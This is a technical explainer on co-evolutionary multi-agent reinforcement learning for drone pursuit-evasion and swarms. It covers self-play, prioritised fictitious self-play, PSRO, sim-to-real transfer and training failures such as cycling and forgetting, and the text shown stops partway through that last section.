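# Co-evolutionary multi-agent reinforcement learning for drone swarms and the safety of agents that adapt to each other

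## What is co-evolutionary learning, and why use it for drones?

In co-evolutionary learning, two or more controllers improve in response to one another during training. The smallest drone example has one pursuer and one evader in the same airspace. The pursuer learns to catch the evader, the evader learns to stay free, and each improvement by one changes the problem the other has to solve. The method interests people who build interceptors against unauthorised drones, because they rarely know in advance how an intruder will fly. It also applies to teams and swarms, where a drone has to fit in with teammates that are still learning.

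### A pursuer and an evader

In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied the two-drone case in simulation and then with real drones. Their four-rotor drones weigh about 40 grams each and fly in an arena 3.6 by 4.8 metres and about two metres high. Each drone has a policy, which is a function that turns what the drone observes into its next action. Here the policy is a neural network. Fifty times a second, it takes in 24 numbers and outputs four, which set the rates of roll, pitch and yaw and the total thrust. A conventional controller running ten times faster turns those commands into rotor speeds.

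A reward is a number that scores each step. In simulation, the pursuer earns up to 10 points for capturing the evader and a little more for closing the distance. A capture means coming within 10 centimetres, measured centre to centre. The evader loses 10 points if caught and earns 0.025 for each step it survives, or 12.5 over a full ten seconds. Both lose points for spinning fast, for jerky commands and for leaving the arena. An episode is one run, which ends when the pursuer captures the evader, either drone leaves the arena, or time runs out. Reinforcement learning is trial and error over many episodes. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected, and less likely otherwise.

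Each drone observes 24 numbers, which cover its own attitude, motion and position, plus the relative position and velocity of the other drone. They leave out the opponent's tilt, its rotor speeds and, most importantly, the policy controlling it.

The standard model for such a problem is the partially observable Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states $S$, and for each agent $i$ a set of actions $A_i$, a set of observations $O_i$ and a reward function $R_i$. All agents act at once, and a function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and actions, not on earlier history. Each agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its own rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count slightly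 less. The same model fits larger groups. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for six simulated drones that play volleyball three against three.

The relation between the agents' rewards determines the type of game. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, all agents share one reward. Mixed-motive games fall between the two. For example, when drones from two delivery companies share an air corridor, each gains by going first, but both lose if they collide. Volleyball is cooperative within each team and competitive between teams. The pursuit game is not quite zero-sum because its designers, to discourage ramming, cut the pursuer's capture bonus when the drones close at more than 1.5 metres per second, while the evader loses the full 10 points at any speed.

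Now suppose that the evader always breaks left when the pursuer comes near. The pursuer's best response is the policy that scores highest against that habit, so it cuts off the left. The evader's best response to this is to break right, and the chase moves on. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

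Here $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected total reward and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. In the left-or-right example, the evader must choose at random at equilibrium because the pursuer can exploit any predictable pattern. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can push an equilibrium policy's average score below a fixed value. This guarantee no longer holds with mixed motives or more players. There may also be several equilibria, and a policy from one can do badly alongside policies from another.

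### When the other agents learn too

Single-agent reinforcement learning assumes a stable environment, in which the same action in the same state leads to the same range of results tomorrow as today. From the pursuer's side, though, the evader is part of the environment. If policies depend on the state alone, for simplicity, the pursuer in effect faces

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$$

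The physics, $P$, stays the same, but the evader's policy, $\pi_{-i}$, changes with every update, so the pursuer's effective environment changes too. This is called non-stationarity. The pursuer's old experience comes from facing an outdated policy, and convergence proofs that require a stable environment no longer apply.

One remedy, used by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, is to freeze the opponents' policies while one drone trains, which makes that stage an ordinary single-agent problem again. The choice of frozen opponents matters a great deal, because a poor choice can leave the two sides cycling through the same strategies.

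The usual remedy for teammates is different. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) classifies the methods by what information agents have and when they have it. Under full central control, one controller reads every drone's observations and picks every drone's action. This requires a dependable link in flight, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of drones. Three drones with six manoeuvres each have 216 combinations, and ten drones have more than 60 million. If every drone learns separately, they don't need the link, but each one again faces the full non-stationarity problem.

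Centralised training with decentralised execution sits between the two. During training, the algorithm may use any information in the simulator, including the true state and the other drones' policies. In flight, each drone acts only on its own observations and any messages its design allows. Many of these methods use a centralised critic, a second network that estimates the team's future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the overall approach as a design principle rather than a single algorithm, and notes that the critic is not used during execution.

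Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used example. It compares the outcome of each action with the critic's estimate and makes actions that did better than expected more probable. It also removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set margin in one update. All the drones on a team train with the same critic, and they may also share a policy network.

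Real designs do not always fit the scheme. In Zhang and colleagues' drone volleyball, each drone runs its own motor skills, but a single strategy network per team controls play centrally. It reads the state of all six drones and assigns a skill to each teammate whenever a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net. A physical team would need a reliable way to get the same state information to every drone at the right moment.

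Memory is another weak point. Amato warns that a policy using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues use networks without memory and list this among their limitations. Memory matters against unknown opponents because an agent can learn their habits only by observing them over time.

### Where the idea comes from

Co-evolution entered computing through evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, vary them and retain the best. In 1990 W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. Alongside them he evolved a population of test cases, which scored well by exposing the networks' errors. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube. *Multi-agent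 Coordination Algorithms for Pursuit-Evasion* (Sun, 2023) also dates artificial-intelligence research on co-evolving pursuers and evaders to 1994, four decades after the first work on pursuit or evasion alone. Researchers later applied reinforcement learning to the same kind of contest in capture the flag, hide-and-seek and the strategy game StarCraft II.

Sun considers learning co-evolutionary when one individual's score depends on the others, whatever method is used to improve them. For drones, that method is usually reinforcement learning, and a genetic algorithm is not required. Co-evolution can be cooperative or competitive. *MatrixWorld* (2023), which presents grid-world software from the same research, also distinguishes symmetric contests, where both sides learn the same skills, from asymmetric ones such as pursuit.

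Self-play is a narrower term for training against current or past versions of policies from the same training process, including policies for two different roles. Such training may produce an arms race, in which each side's gains force the other to adapt. The capture rate can therefore stay flat while both sides improve rapidly. Sun takes from biology four ways an arms race can end: one side drives out the other, one side reaches its optimum first, the two settle into equilibrium, or they cycle.

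Adversarial training is the broadest of these terms and covers any training with conflicting objectives. Often only one side learns, as when an engineer trains an attacker against a finished controller, and this is not co-evolution because the controller doesn't adapt to the attacker.

### Why use it, and why drones are hard

The main argument for co-evolution is that a learning evader keeps giving the pursuer new problems to solve. A programmer can write an evader that hovers, circles or backs away from the nearest threat, but a pursuer trained only against those may fail against anything else. Older methods are still strong alternatives. Differential-game methods give guarantees when their assumptions about dynamics and information hold, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues themselves cite an interceptor with onboard perception and a physical net that has caught a target moving at 5 metres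 per second.

Co-evolution may also help one side more than the other. Sun co-evolved 8 pursuers and 30 evaders over 30 generations in a 40-by-40 grid. The co-evolved evaders coped better with varied opponents than evaders that had trained against random movers or against one well-trained set of pursuers. The co-evolved pursuers were not significantly better than pursuers that had trained against random movers. This is discouraging for anyone building an interceptor, but it may not carry over to flight, because agents that hop between grid cells have no momentum.

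Drones add difficulties that board games and grids lack, the first of which is speed. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues recorded a pursuer flying at 4.87 metres per second, fast enough to cross their arena in about one second. Their simulation includes a 20-millisecond delay between command and action, during which a drone at that speed travels almost 10 centimetres, roughly the capture radius. A four-rotor drone must also tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so a late decision is hard to correct.

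Penalizing crashes does not rule them out. In a version of Sun's game where 20 pursuers had to surround 5 evaders, the penalty for a collision was 12 points and the reward for a capture was 10. Collisions still occurred after more than a thousand rounds of training, and conflicts became more common as the pursuers grew more efficient.

An outdoor drone also has to find its opponent with its own cameras or other sensors, and it may lose radio contact with its teammates. Laboratory flights often avoid these problems. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used a motion-capture system, a set of fixed external cameras, to supply each drone's position and orientation 100 times a second, and ran the policies on a computer on the ground.

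The policies were trained in simulation but had to work on real drones. One full training run used 1.3 billion steps of adversarial practice, equal to about 300 days in the air, which would be impractical with real drones. To help the policies tolerate errors in the simulated physics, the team randomly varied mass by up to 10 per cent, thrust by up to 20 per cent, and drag from half to double its nominal value. The policies then flew on real drones without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer. Some mismatch remained, as the simulator let the two drones pass through each other. Real propeller guards could touch before the drones' centres came within 10 centimetres, so the team widened the capture radius to 15 centimetres for the flights.

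### Swarms and duels

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate largely through local information, without one controller directing each machine. Much of the flight evidence on co-evolution comes from tests with fewer drones than a swarm would have. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew 42 engagements, all one against one, and in 19 of them both drones ran learned policies. The earlier flights they review were more limited. Chen, Yu and colleagues flew several real pursuers at up to 1 metre per second, but their evader existed only in software and did not learn. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz flew a real pursuer against a virtual evader.

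Larger numbers of agents appear only in simpler settings. The volleyball experiments use a physically detailed simulation, but three drones under one strategy network are barely a swarm. Sun ran up to 2,048 agents in a grid world, with capture rates near 100 per cent in most trials. That method combined a learned search policy with other planning methods. Duels cannot test problems specific to swarms, such as teammates getting in each other's way, lost messages, or the difficulty of working out which drone earned a shared reward. Good results in duels are therefore weak evidence about swarms, and none of these experiments involved field use.

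### Three cases of adaptation

Agents can adapt at different times, and the risks depend on when they do. In the most studied case, all the learning happens in training, usually in a simulator, where a crash damages nothing and engineers can stop and test. The result is a fixed policy, meaning that its network weights no longer change. A drone with a fixed policy can still adjust its flight path many times a second in response to an opponent, but the way it responds stays the same.

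A fixed policy may then meet an adversary that still learns. The adversary might watch several flights, or obtain a copy of the policy and train against it in simulation. Either way, it is searching for a best response to a drone whose weights cannot change. The 42 flights did not test this, because the opponents were also fixed, except for a human operator who could have learned from one flight to the next but took part in only six.

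The remaining case is online learning, in which the drones keep updating their weights from experience after deployment. Amato notes that agents without a centralised training phase must all learn during their live interactions, with no prior coordination. The drones then face non-stationarity in real flight rather than in a simulator. Exploration can cause a crash, and a drone's policy may have changed since it last passed a test.

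## How are drones trained against opponents that also learn?

Methods for training drones against learning opponents differ in which versions of the opponent the drones face and whether the opponent changes while they train. These choices determine how much simulated flight the training needs and what its designers must assume about the game.

### Updating both sides at once

In simultaneous updating, the current pursuer and evader fly a batch of episodes against each other. The algorithm adjusts each policy using that side's own rewards, discards the batch and repeats the process with the updated pair. This loop requires the fewest computing resources because both sides learn from every flight and the computer stores no old opponents.

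Independent learning works well only if each agent's opponent changes slowly. PPO limits the size of each update, but after hundreds of updates the pursuer may still face an evader quite unlike those it practised against earlier. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found that agents trained independently can overfit to one another, doing well against the policies they trained with and worse against others.

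### Taking turns

Alternating updates keep the learner's environment stable by freezing one side at a time. The pursuer trains for a set number of steps while the evader's weights stay fixed, then the evader trains against a fixed pursuer.

Only one side learns from each flight, so giving both sides the same number of updates takes about twice as many flights as training both at once. The designer also has to choose how long each stage lasts. A short stage may end before the learner has found a good response, while a long one gives it time to specialise against a single opponent.

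Xiao and Feroskhan used this loop for drones in 2024, training each side only against the newest version of the other. Latest-opponent training assumes that a policy that beats the newest opponent will also beat the older ones. This assumption is reasonable if each improvement is a gain in general skill, such as tighter turning, but it fails in a non-transitive game, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

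### Keeping old opponents

Fictitious self-play guards against this by saving a copy of each policy after every stage. In each new episode, the learner plays against an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the saved copies. The method is based on fictitious play, a game-theory procedure in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past behaviour. When both players do this in a two-player zero-sum game, their average behaviour converges to a Nash equilibrium.

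Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, combined fictitious play with neural networks. Their method approached an equilibrium in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, where common reinforcement-learning methods diverged. The theory applies only partly to drones because it concerns the average of all past policies, whereas a drone normally uses only the newest one, and because training finds only an approximate best response.

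A policy network of the size that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used has about 240,000 weights, so a saved copy takes only roughly one megabyte. The larger drawback of keeping many opponents is that the learner practices less against each one. With 13 opponents in the pool, each gets only a thirteenth of the flights, and the learner may already beat most of them.

In *Autonomous Drone Combat*, Hansen, Louette and colleagues tested how much occasional practice against old opponents helps. In their simulator, built at the University of Liège, an attacking drone tries to reach a fixed point and a defending drone tries to stop it by colliding with it. Both drones observe the full state of the game. The baseline was decentralised learning, in which both sides updated simultaneously, each with its own critic. The team compared this with what it called self-play, in which the defender had a 20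 per cent chance, after each block of 10 million steps, of next facing a randomly chosen old attacker instead of the current one. Both methods are self-play in the broader sense, so the comparison tests the effect of adding old attackers. Each training run lasted a billion steps and produced 100 saved versions of each side.

The team rated these versions with Elo, the chess system that estimates relative strength from results. The final defender scored about 1350 under decentralised learning and about 1450 with the old attackers included. Within one pool of players, a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. However, the two ratings appear to come from separate pools, since the team reports 50,000 contests, the total if 100 attackers each face 100 defenders five times. The higher rating could therefore partly reflect weaker attackers.

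Defenders trained with decentralised learning won slightly more often against attackers from the same stage of training, but their win rate against early attackers fell after about 600 million steps. Defenders that had trained against older attackers kept more of their ability against early ones, although their results varied more. This suggests that even occasional practice against stored opponents helps a defender keep old skills, but the evidence comes from simulations with one drone on each side.

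### Giving hard opponents more practice

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) also keeps a pool of opponents, but samples them according to how well the learner does against them. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) used it to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, which has many non-transitive strategies. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. Gavin and Bronz have since adopted PFSP for net-carrying interceptor drones.

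Sánchez Roncero and colleagues mix PFSP with uniform sampling. In their formula, the probability of meeting opponent $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{g}{N} + (1-g)\,\frac{c_j^{\,n}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k^{\,n}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of opponents in the pool and $c_j$ is one minus the learner's win rate against opponent $j$, so a harder opponent has a higher $c_j$. The exponent $n$ sets how strongly the formula favours hard opponents. The number $g$, between 0 and 1, is the share of practice spread equally over the pool.

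Suppose a pursuer wins 90, 50 and 20 per cent of its episodes against three stored evaders. With $n = 2$, the squared difficulties are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The hardest evader therefore gets 0.64/0.90, or 71 per cent, of the prioritised practice. With $g = 0.7$, its total share is $0.7/3 + 0.3 \times 0.71$, or about 45 per cent.

| Win rate against the evader | $c_j$ | $c_j^2$ | Share with $g = 0.7$ | Share with $g = 0$ |
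|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 24% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 32% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 45% | 71% |

With $g = 0$, the pursuer almost never meets the easy evader again and could lose the ability to catch it, and the sampler would not detect this until the next measurement. With $g = 0.7$, the pursuer still spends nearly a quarter of its practice on the easy evader. Setting $g = 1$ gives plain fictitious self-play.

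PFSP needs extra simulated flights to measure win rates, and these added about 6 per cent to the main training in Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' experiments. It also favours opponents that the learner rarely beats, on the assumption that they are worth practising against. An opponent that the learner can never beat would therefore take up a large share of the flights and teach it little.

### Policy-space response oracles

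Uniform sampling ignores results, and PFSP looks only at the current learner's win rates. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, use the results of all the stored policies against one another. An oracle in this sense is a procedure that returns a good response to given opponents, and in practice it is a reinforcement-learning run. The loop goes as follows:

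1. Start with one or more policies for each side.
2. Fly every pursuer against every evader in simulation, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture for each side, which gives every stored policy a probability. One common choice is the Nash equilibrium of the table.
4. Train a new pursuer against evaders drawn from the evaders' mixture, and a new evader against pursuers drawn from the pursuers' mixture.
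5. Add the new policies to the pools, fill in the missing results and repeat.

In the left-or-right chase described earlier, the pursuer catches the evader by cutting off the correct side. Each starts with one policy: the pursuer cuts off the left, and the evader breaks left. The evader's best response is to break right, so that policy is added to its pool. At the table's equilibrium the evader now always breaks right, so the pursuer adds a policy that cuts off the right. With two policies each, the pursuer and evader reach a new equilibrium in which both choose left or right with equal probability. No new policy can do better against that mixture, so the loop can stop. If each trained only against the other's latest policy, they would keep switching sides.

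The other training loops are special cases of PSRO with simpler mixtures of opponents. Putting all the probability on the opponent that is still learning gives simultaneous updating, putting it all on the newest finished opponent gives latest-opponent training, and spreading it equally over all finished opponents gives fictitious self-play.

In a two-player game with a finite number of strategies, a training loop can repeatedly compute the equilibrium mixture of the strategies found so far and add an exact best response to it. This loop eventually reaches an equilibrium of the whole game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Drone designers cannot rely on this result because a drone's neural network has far too many possible settings to list, and reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses.

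An equilibrium mixture may also give some stored policies zero probability. The new policy then gets no practice against them and may do badly if it meets one. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum probability, which serves the same purpose as the uniform share in the PFSP formula.

Filling in the payoff table can take a lot of computation. With $K$ policies for each of $m$ players, it has $K^m$ entries, and each entry requires many simulated flights. At twenty policies per player, the table has 400 entries for two players and 160,000 for four. Training each new policy from scratch also means relearning basic skills every time. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies together and avoids storing the full table, but each learner works with slightly outdated copies of the others.

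A whole team can count as one player, as each side does in Zhang and colleagues' drone volleyball. *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) applied PSRO to a simulated swarm of 25 drones that had to reach a defended objective on a flat map. The defence included fixed anti-aircraft sites and three mobile interceptors, and only the interceptors learned. Jiang treated the game as zero-sum so that linear programming could compute the equilibrium mixture exactly. Eight rounds took about 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and about five hours with 200 drones.

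The swarm trained with PSRO succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials, compared with 23 to 35 per cent for a swarm trained only against scripted interceptors. A hand-written controller succeeded every time. PSRO may not have caused the failure, because Jiang also trained the swarm to follow changing priorities, such as speed or survival, and a swarm trained that way without PSRO did almost as badly.

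Jiang also tested whether PSRO reduced exploitability, which is how much more an opponent gets by training specifically against a policy than it would get at equilibrium. Jiang trained new interceptors against frozen copies of each swarm. Their average rewards were 0.24 against the PSRO swarm and −0.39 against the other, too close to distinguish given the spread between runs. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a roughly tenfold advantage for PSRO, but this disappeared after Jiang corrected a reward that had led both swarms to stay away from the objective. The swarm was still improving when training stopped, so a longer run could change the ranking. So far, the experiment gives no evidence that PSRO is worth using for swarms.

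### Population training on real quadrotors

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues built a lighter version of PSRO, without the full payoff table, for their one-against-one pursuit game. Before each round, or generation, they measured only the current policy's win rate against each stored opponent and put these rates into the PFSP formula, with $g = 0.7$ and $n = 2$.

Both roles began with 50 million steps of practice against scripted opponents. In each of the 13 generations that followed, a new pursuer and a new evader trained separately for 50 million steps apiece against frozen opponents from earlier generations. Each started from its predecessor's weights, so it did not have to relearn how to fly. By the last generation, the pool for each role held 13 learned policies and one entry for scripted opponents, so the uniform share guaranteed even the easiest of the 14 entries 5 per cent of the practice.

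The team compared PFSP with uniform sampling from the same kind of pool and with its own version of Xiao and Feroskhan's latest-opponent training. Each method had three training runs. In the final simulated tests, every policy played 1,024 episodes against each opponent, without random changes to the physics. The main measure, the Balanced score, is the lower of the win rates of a run's pursuer and evader against learned opponents, so a run with a strong pursuer and a weak evader scores badly. PFSP averaged 0.59, uniform sampling 0.40 and latest-opponent training 0.27.

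The gap is large, but the choice of opponents probably widens it. Each method's policies faced those of the other two methods, so the latest-opponent policies met two sets of population-trained opponents, while the PFSP policies met one such set and the weaker latest-opponent set. In a fairer test, with starting positions spread over the arena, the pursuers faced evaders from all three methods in equal proportion. The PFSP pursuers still did best but caught only 43 per cent of the evaders. Doubling the time limit to 20 seconds raised this to 44 per cent.

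Pursuers trained with uniform sampling did better against evaders on scripted paths, mainly because those trained with PFSP caught fewer hovering targets. The PFSP sampler gave hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders a single score, so success against the moving evaders lowered that score and reduced practice against the hovering ones. In three extra runs with a separate score for hovering, the pursuers caught hovering targets again.

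The team used two Crazyflie research quadrotors to fly the 42 real engagements, which lasted up to 12 seconds each. The potential-field evader in the table follows a script that steers it away from the pursuer and the walls.

| Pursuer | Evader | Flights | Captures | Escapes | Left the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFSP | Hovering | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PFSP | Circling | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PFSP | Potential-field | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
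| PFSP | Human operator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PFSP | PFSP | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| PFSP | Uniform sampling | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| PFSP | Latest-opponent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform sampling | PFSP | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest-opponent | PFSP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human operator | PFSP | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Scripted | PFSP | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The PFSP pursuer captured the evader in 27 of its 31 flights. Against the evader trained with uniform sampling, it succeeded in only two of five flights, and it left the arena in two of the others. The PFSP evader escaped from the human operator and the scripted pursuer every time, but from learned pursuers in only 3 of 11 flights. The latest-opponent pursuer, whose training method scored worst in simulation, caught the PFSP evader in two of three flights. There were too few flights per pairing to rank the training methods, but the hardware results are good evidence that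 the policies can control real drones in this arena.

### Opponents that design the scenario

An opponent can also learn to choose the conditions of the contest. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, studied this in a grid game in which four defenders hold one end of a board 10 lanes wide. The attacker decides when to create each enemy unit, in which lane, and with what speed, range, strength and armour, and the unit then advances by a fixed rule. Stronger units use disproportionately more of a limited energy supply, so the attacker cannot fill the board with unbeatable ones.

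The attacker and the defending team learned at the same time for 500 episodes, and Hill averaged the results over 100 training runs. The defenders survived for 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random. The attacker learned to send units down both edges of the board at nearly the same time, which it did in 94 per cent of episodes. After training against random defenders, it did so in only 13.7 per cent. Defenders that trained against a random attacker also showed little coordination.

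These comparisons support the claim that a capable opponent encourages more elaborate tactics. They don't show that the resulting defenders are more robust, because Hill did not test the differently trained teams against the same unfamiliar attackers. The episode counts are also hard to compare directly, since an attacker has less time to produce a pattern when random defenders lose after 14 steps.

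For drones, a similar generator could choose the number of intruders, their entry points and their top speeds. It would add variety that a pool of past pursuers and evaders lacks, because every policy there learned under the same basic set-up. The designer would still have to decide what the generator may change and how much each change counts against it. Hill's agents move on a grid without flight physics, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for aircraft.

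### From simulation to flight

Whichever loop the designers choose, the opponents and the physics are both simulated. Domain randomisation, the practice of varying quantities such as mass and drag at random, deals with errors in the physics. The algorithm looks for a policy that does well on average over those variations:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of physical values, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and $J$ is the policy's expected total reward under those values. Besides mass, thrust and drag, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues varied the drones' resistance to rotation and their motors' response time by up to 20 per cent, and the settings of the low-level flight controller by up to 10 per cent.

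A policy that performs well on average can still fail under an unusual combination of values. Randomisation also cannot prepare a policy for an effect that the simulator leaves out. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, for example, model drag but not wind or the downward air flow from the other drone. Very wide ranges are risky too, because a policy without memory cannot work out over time which values apply to its own drone and so needs one way of flying that suits them all. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that indiscriminate randomisation can reduce performance.

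Zero-shot transfer to a motion-capture room tests whether the policy can cope with real motors, delays and air flow. Success there is stronger evidence than any simulation score, particularly when both drones are real. Outdoor flight is a harder test because an interceptor would not normally have the information and conditions available in the room.

In Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' flights, motion capture supplied the evader's position, so the pursuer never had to recover after losing sight of it. The policy also relied on the evader's velocity. When the team hid that velocity in simulation, pursuit slowed and captures fell. Outdoors, the drone would have to estimate the velocity from its own sensors, and the estimate would be worst when the evader was distant or turning sharply.

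The flights also all began in much the same way, with both drones hovering at set positions about three metres apart, fully charged and with no obstacles between them. In simulation, when the team used 60 different starting arrangements, the Balanced score fell from 0.59 to 0.44 for the PFSP policies and from 0.40 to 0.19 for uniform sampling. The team did not repeat that test in real flights. Both drones were also the same model, whereas an intruder could be faster or heavier than the interceptor.

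In the laboratory, a pursuer only had to get close to an evader to capture it, whereas the net-carrying interceptor that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues cite had to physically catch its target. The net's target flew at 5 metres per second, faster than the peak of 3.31 among the captured laboratory evaders with flight logs. But the laboratory evaders manoeuvred much harder, accelerating at up to 17.95 metres per second squared, compared with 4.9 for the net's target. Neither result shows that a learned pursuer can find and physically catch an evader outdoors when it manoeuvres as hard as the laboratory evaders did.

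## Why can mutual adaptation cycle, forget or collapse?

Two learners can each improve at every update and still end up no better than when they started. This happens even in the left-or-right chase, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The smallest cycle

Let the pursuer cut off the left with probability $\tfrac12 + x$, and let the evader break left with probability $\tfrac12 + y$. The pursuer makes a capture when both choose the same side, so the chance of a capture is

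$$\left(\tfrac12+x\right)\left(\tfrac12+y\right)+\left(\tfrac12-x\right)\left(\tfrac12-y\right)=\tfrac12+2xy$$

Only the product of $x$ and $y$ matters, so the game reduces to $V = xy$. The pursuer chooses $x$ to raise $V$, and the evader chooses $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where each player picks either side with probability 1/2.

Suppose that both learn by gradient steps, meaning that each makes a small change in the direction that improves its own result fastest. The slope of $V$ is $y$ for the pursuer and $x$ for the evader. If both move at once with step size $s$, then

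$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - s\,x_t$$

Squaring and adding these gives the squared distance from the equilibrium. The terms containing $xy$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+s^2)\left(x_t^2 + y_t^2\right)$$

The squared distance therefore grows by a factor of $1 + s^2$ at every step. With $s = 0.1$, it grows by 1 per cent per step, so after 100 steps the distance itself has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64.

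The two policies spiral outward, completing a lap in about 63 steps. Each change improves a policy against its opponent's current behavior. In the real chase, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral stops widening once both policies are almost fully predictable, and they keep switching sides from there.

Smaller steps slow the growth without reversing it. With $s = 0.01$, the learners need 1,000 steps to turn through the same angle, and the distance grows by about 5 per cent. If the learners take turns, so that the evader responds to the pursuer's new $x$ instead of the old one, the path becomes a closed loop but never reaches the equilibrium. A drone's policy has far more than one adjustable number, so this example cannot be used to predict how a real training run will behave. It does prove that cycling can occur without a software error, sensor noise or a badly chosen reward.

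### What averaging can and cannot do

Suppose the pursuer starts at $x = 0.1$, cutting off the left 60 per cent of the time, and the evader starts at $y = 0$. After one lap with $s = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.1 to 0.137. But their average position over the lap is only about 0.006 from the equilibrium, because the time spent favouring each side nearly cancels out.

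This is why practice against stored opponents helps. When a pursuer trains against evaders from the whole lap, they break left about as often as right overall. The slope it follows is the average of their $y$ values, which is close to zero, so it gains little by favouring either side. If it trained against only the newest evader, it would adapt to that evader's current habit.

The convergence result for fictitious play concerns this average behaviour. It is hard to obtain from neural networks because averaging the weights of two networks does not average what they do. Averaging the weights of a network that breaks left and one that breaks right might produce a drone that flies straight ahead. To get the average behaviour, designers must either keep the old networks and pick one at random for each flight, or train another network to imitate the mixture, as Heinrich and Silver did.

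The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever in games that are not zero-sum. Most drone rewards create such games, because they penalize one side for crashes or jerky flight without giving the other side a matching gain. Population training is still a sensible method for drones, but it may not help in every case, so its benefit has to be measured each time.

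### Five different failures

Researchers on co-evolution described the main training failures long before anyone trained drones this way. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied them in "number games", where a player is just one or more numbers. Because the numbers are visible, a researcher can compare how well a player seems to do against its opponents with how good it is by an outside measure.

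**Cycling** means returning to old strategies through a series of apparent improvements. Suppose each player has two numbers, and two players compare only the number on which they differ least, with the higher value winning. Let A be (1, 6), B be (4, 5) and C be (2, 4). A beats B and B beats C on the second number, but C beats A on the first. A learner can therefore move from A to C to B and back to A, beating its previous strategy at every step, even though the move from A to C lowers the sum of its numbers from 7 to 6.

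**Forgetting** happens when a policy loses a skill that an earlier version of it had. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training against a new opponent can overwrite what it learned against an old one. Cycling can happen without forgetting, as in $V = xy$, where the players have no skills to lose. But forgetting gives an opponent a reason to return to old strategies that the learner can no longer counter.

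Sun's grid experiments produced both cycling and forgetting. In one version, pursuers and evaders trained only against each other's current policies. When Sun tested every generation of evaders against every generation of pursuers, the capture rate for a given set of pursuers rose and fell periodically from one generation of evaders to the next. The cycles were weaker when the pursuers trained against all past evaders while the evaders still faced only the current pursuers. When both sides trained against all past opponents, the evaders kept each skill after learning it. Sun also noticed that the swings in training performance shrank over 30 generations but grew again when training continued to about 100, so a run that seems to have settled may become unstable again with more training.

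Storing old opponents does not always prevent forgetting. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared four methods on simulated wheeled robots, one chasing and one fleeing, with ten runs per method. The robots learned by an evolutionary method rather than by reinforcement learning. Three of the methods kept archives of old opponents, but under all three the robots sometimes got worse against opponents from other generations. Under the fourth method, the robots improved steadily. This method retrained copies of some robots against ten opponents, tested them against a full set of 80, and kept a copy only if it outperformed a robot already in the population. This made it harder for robots that had improved only against a few recent opponents to replace robots with more general skill.

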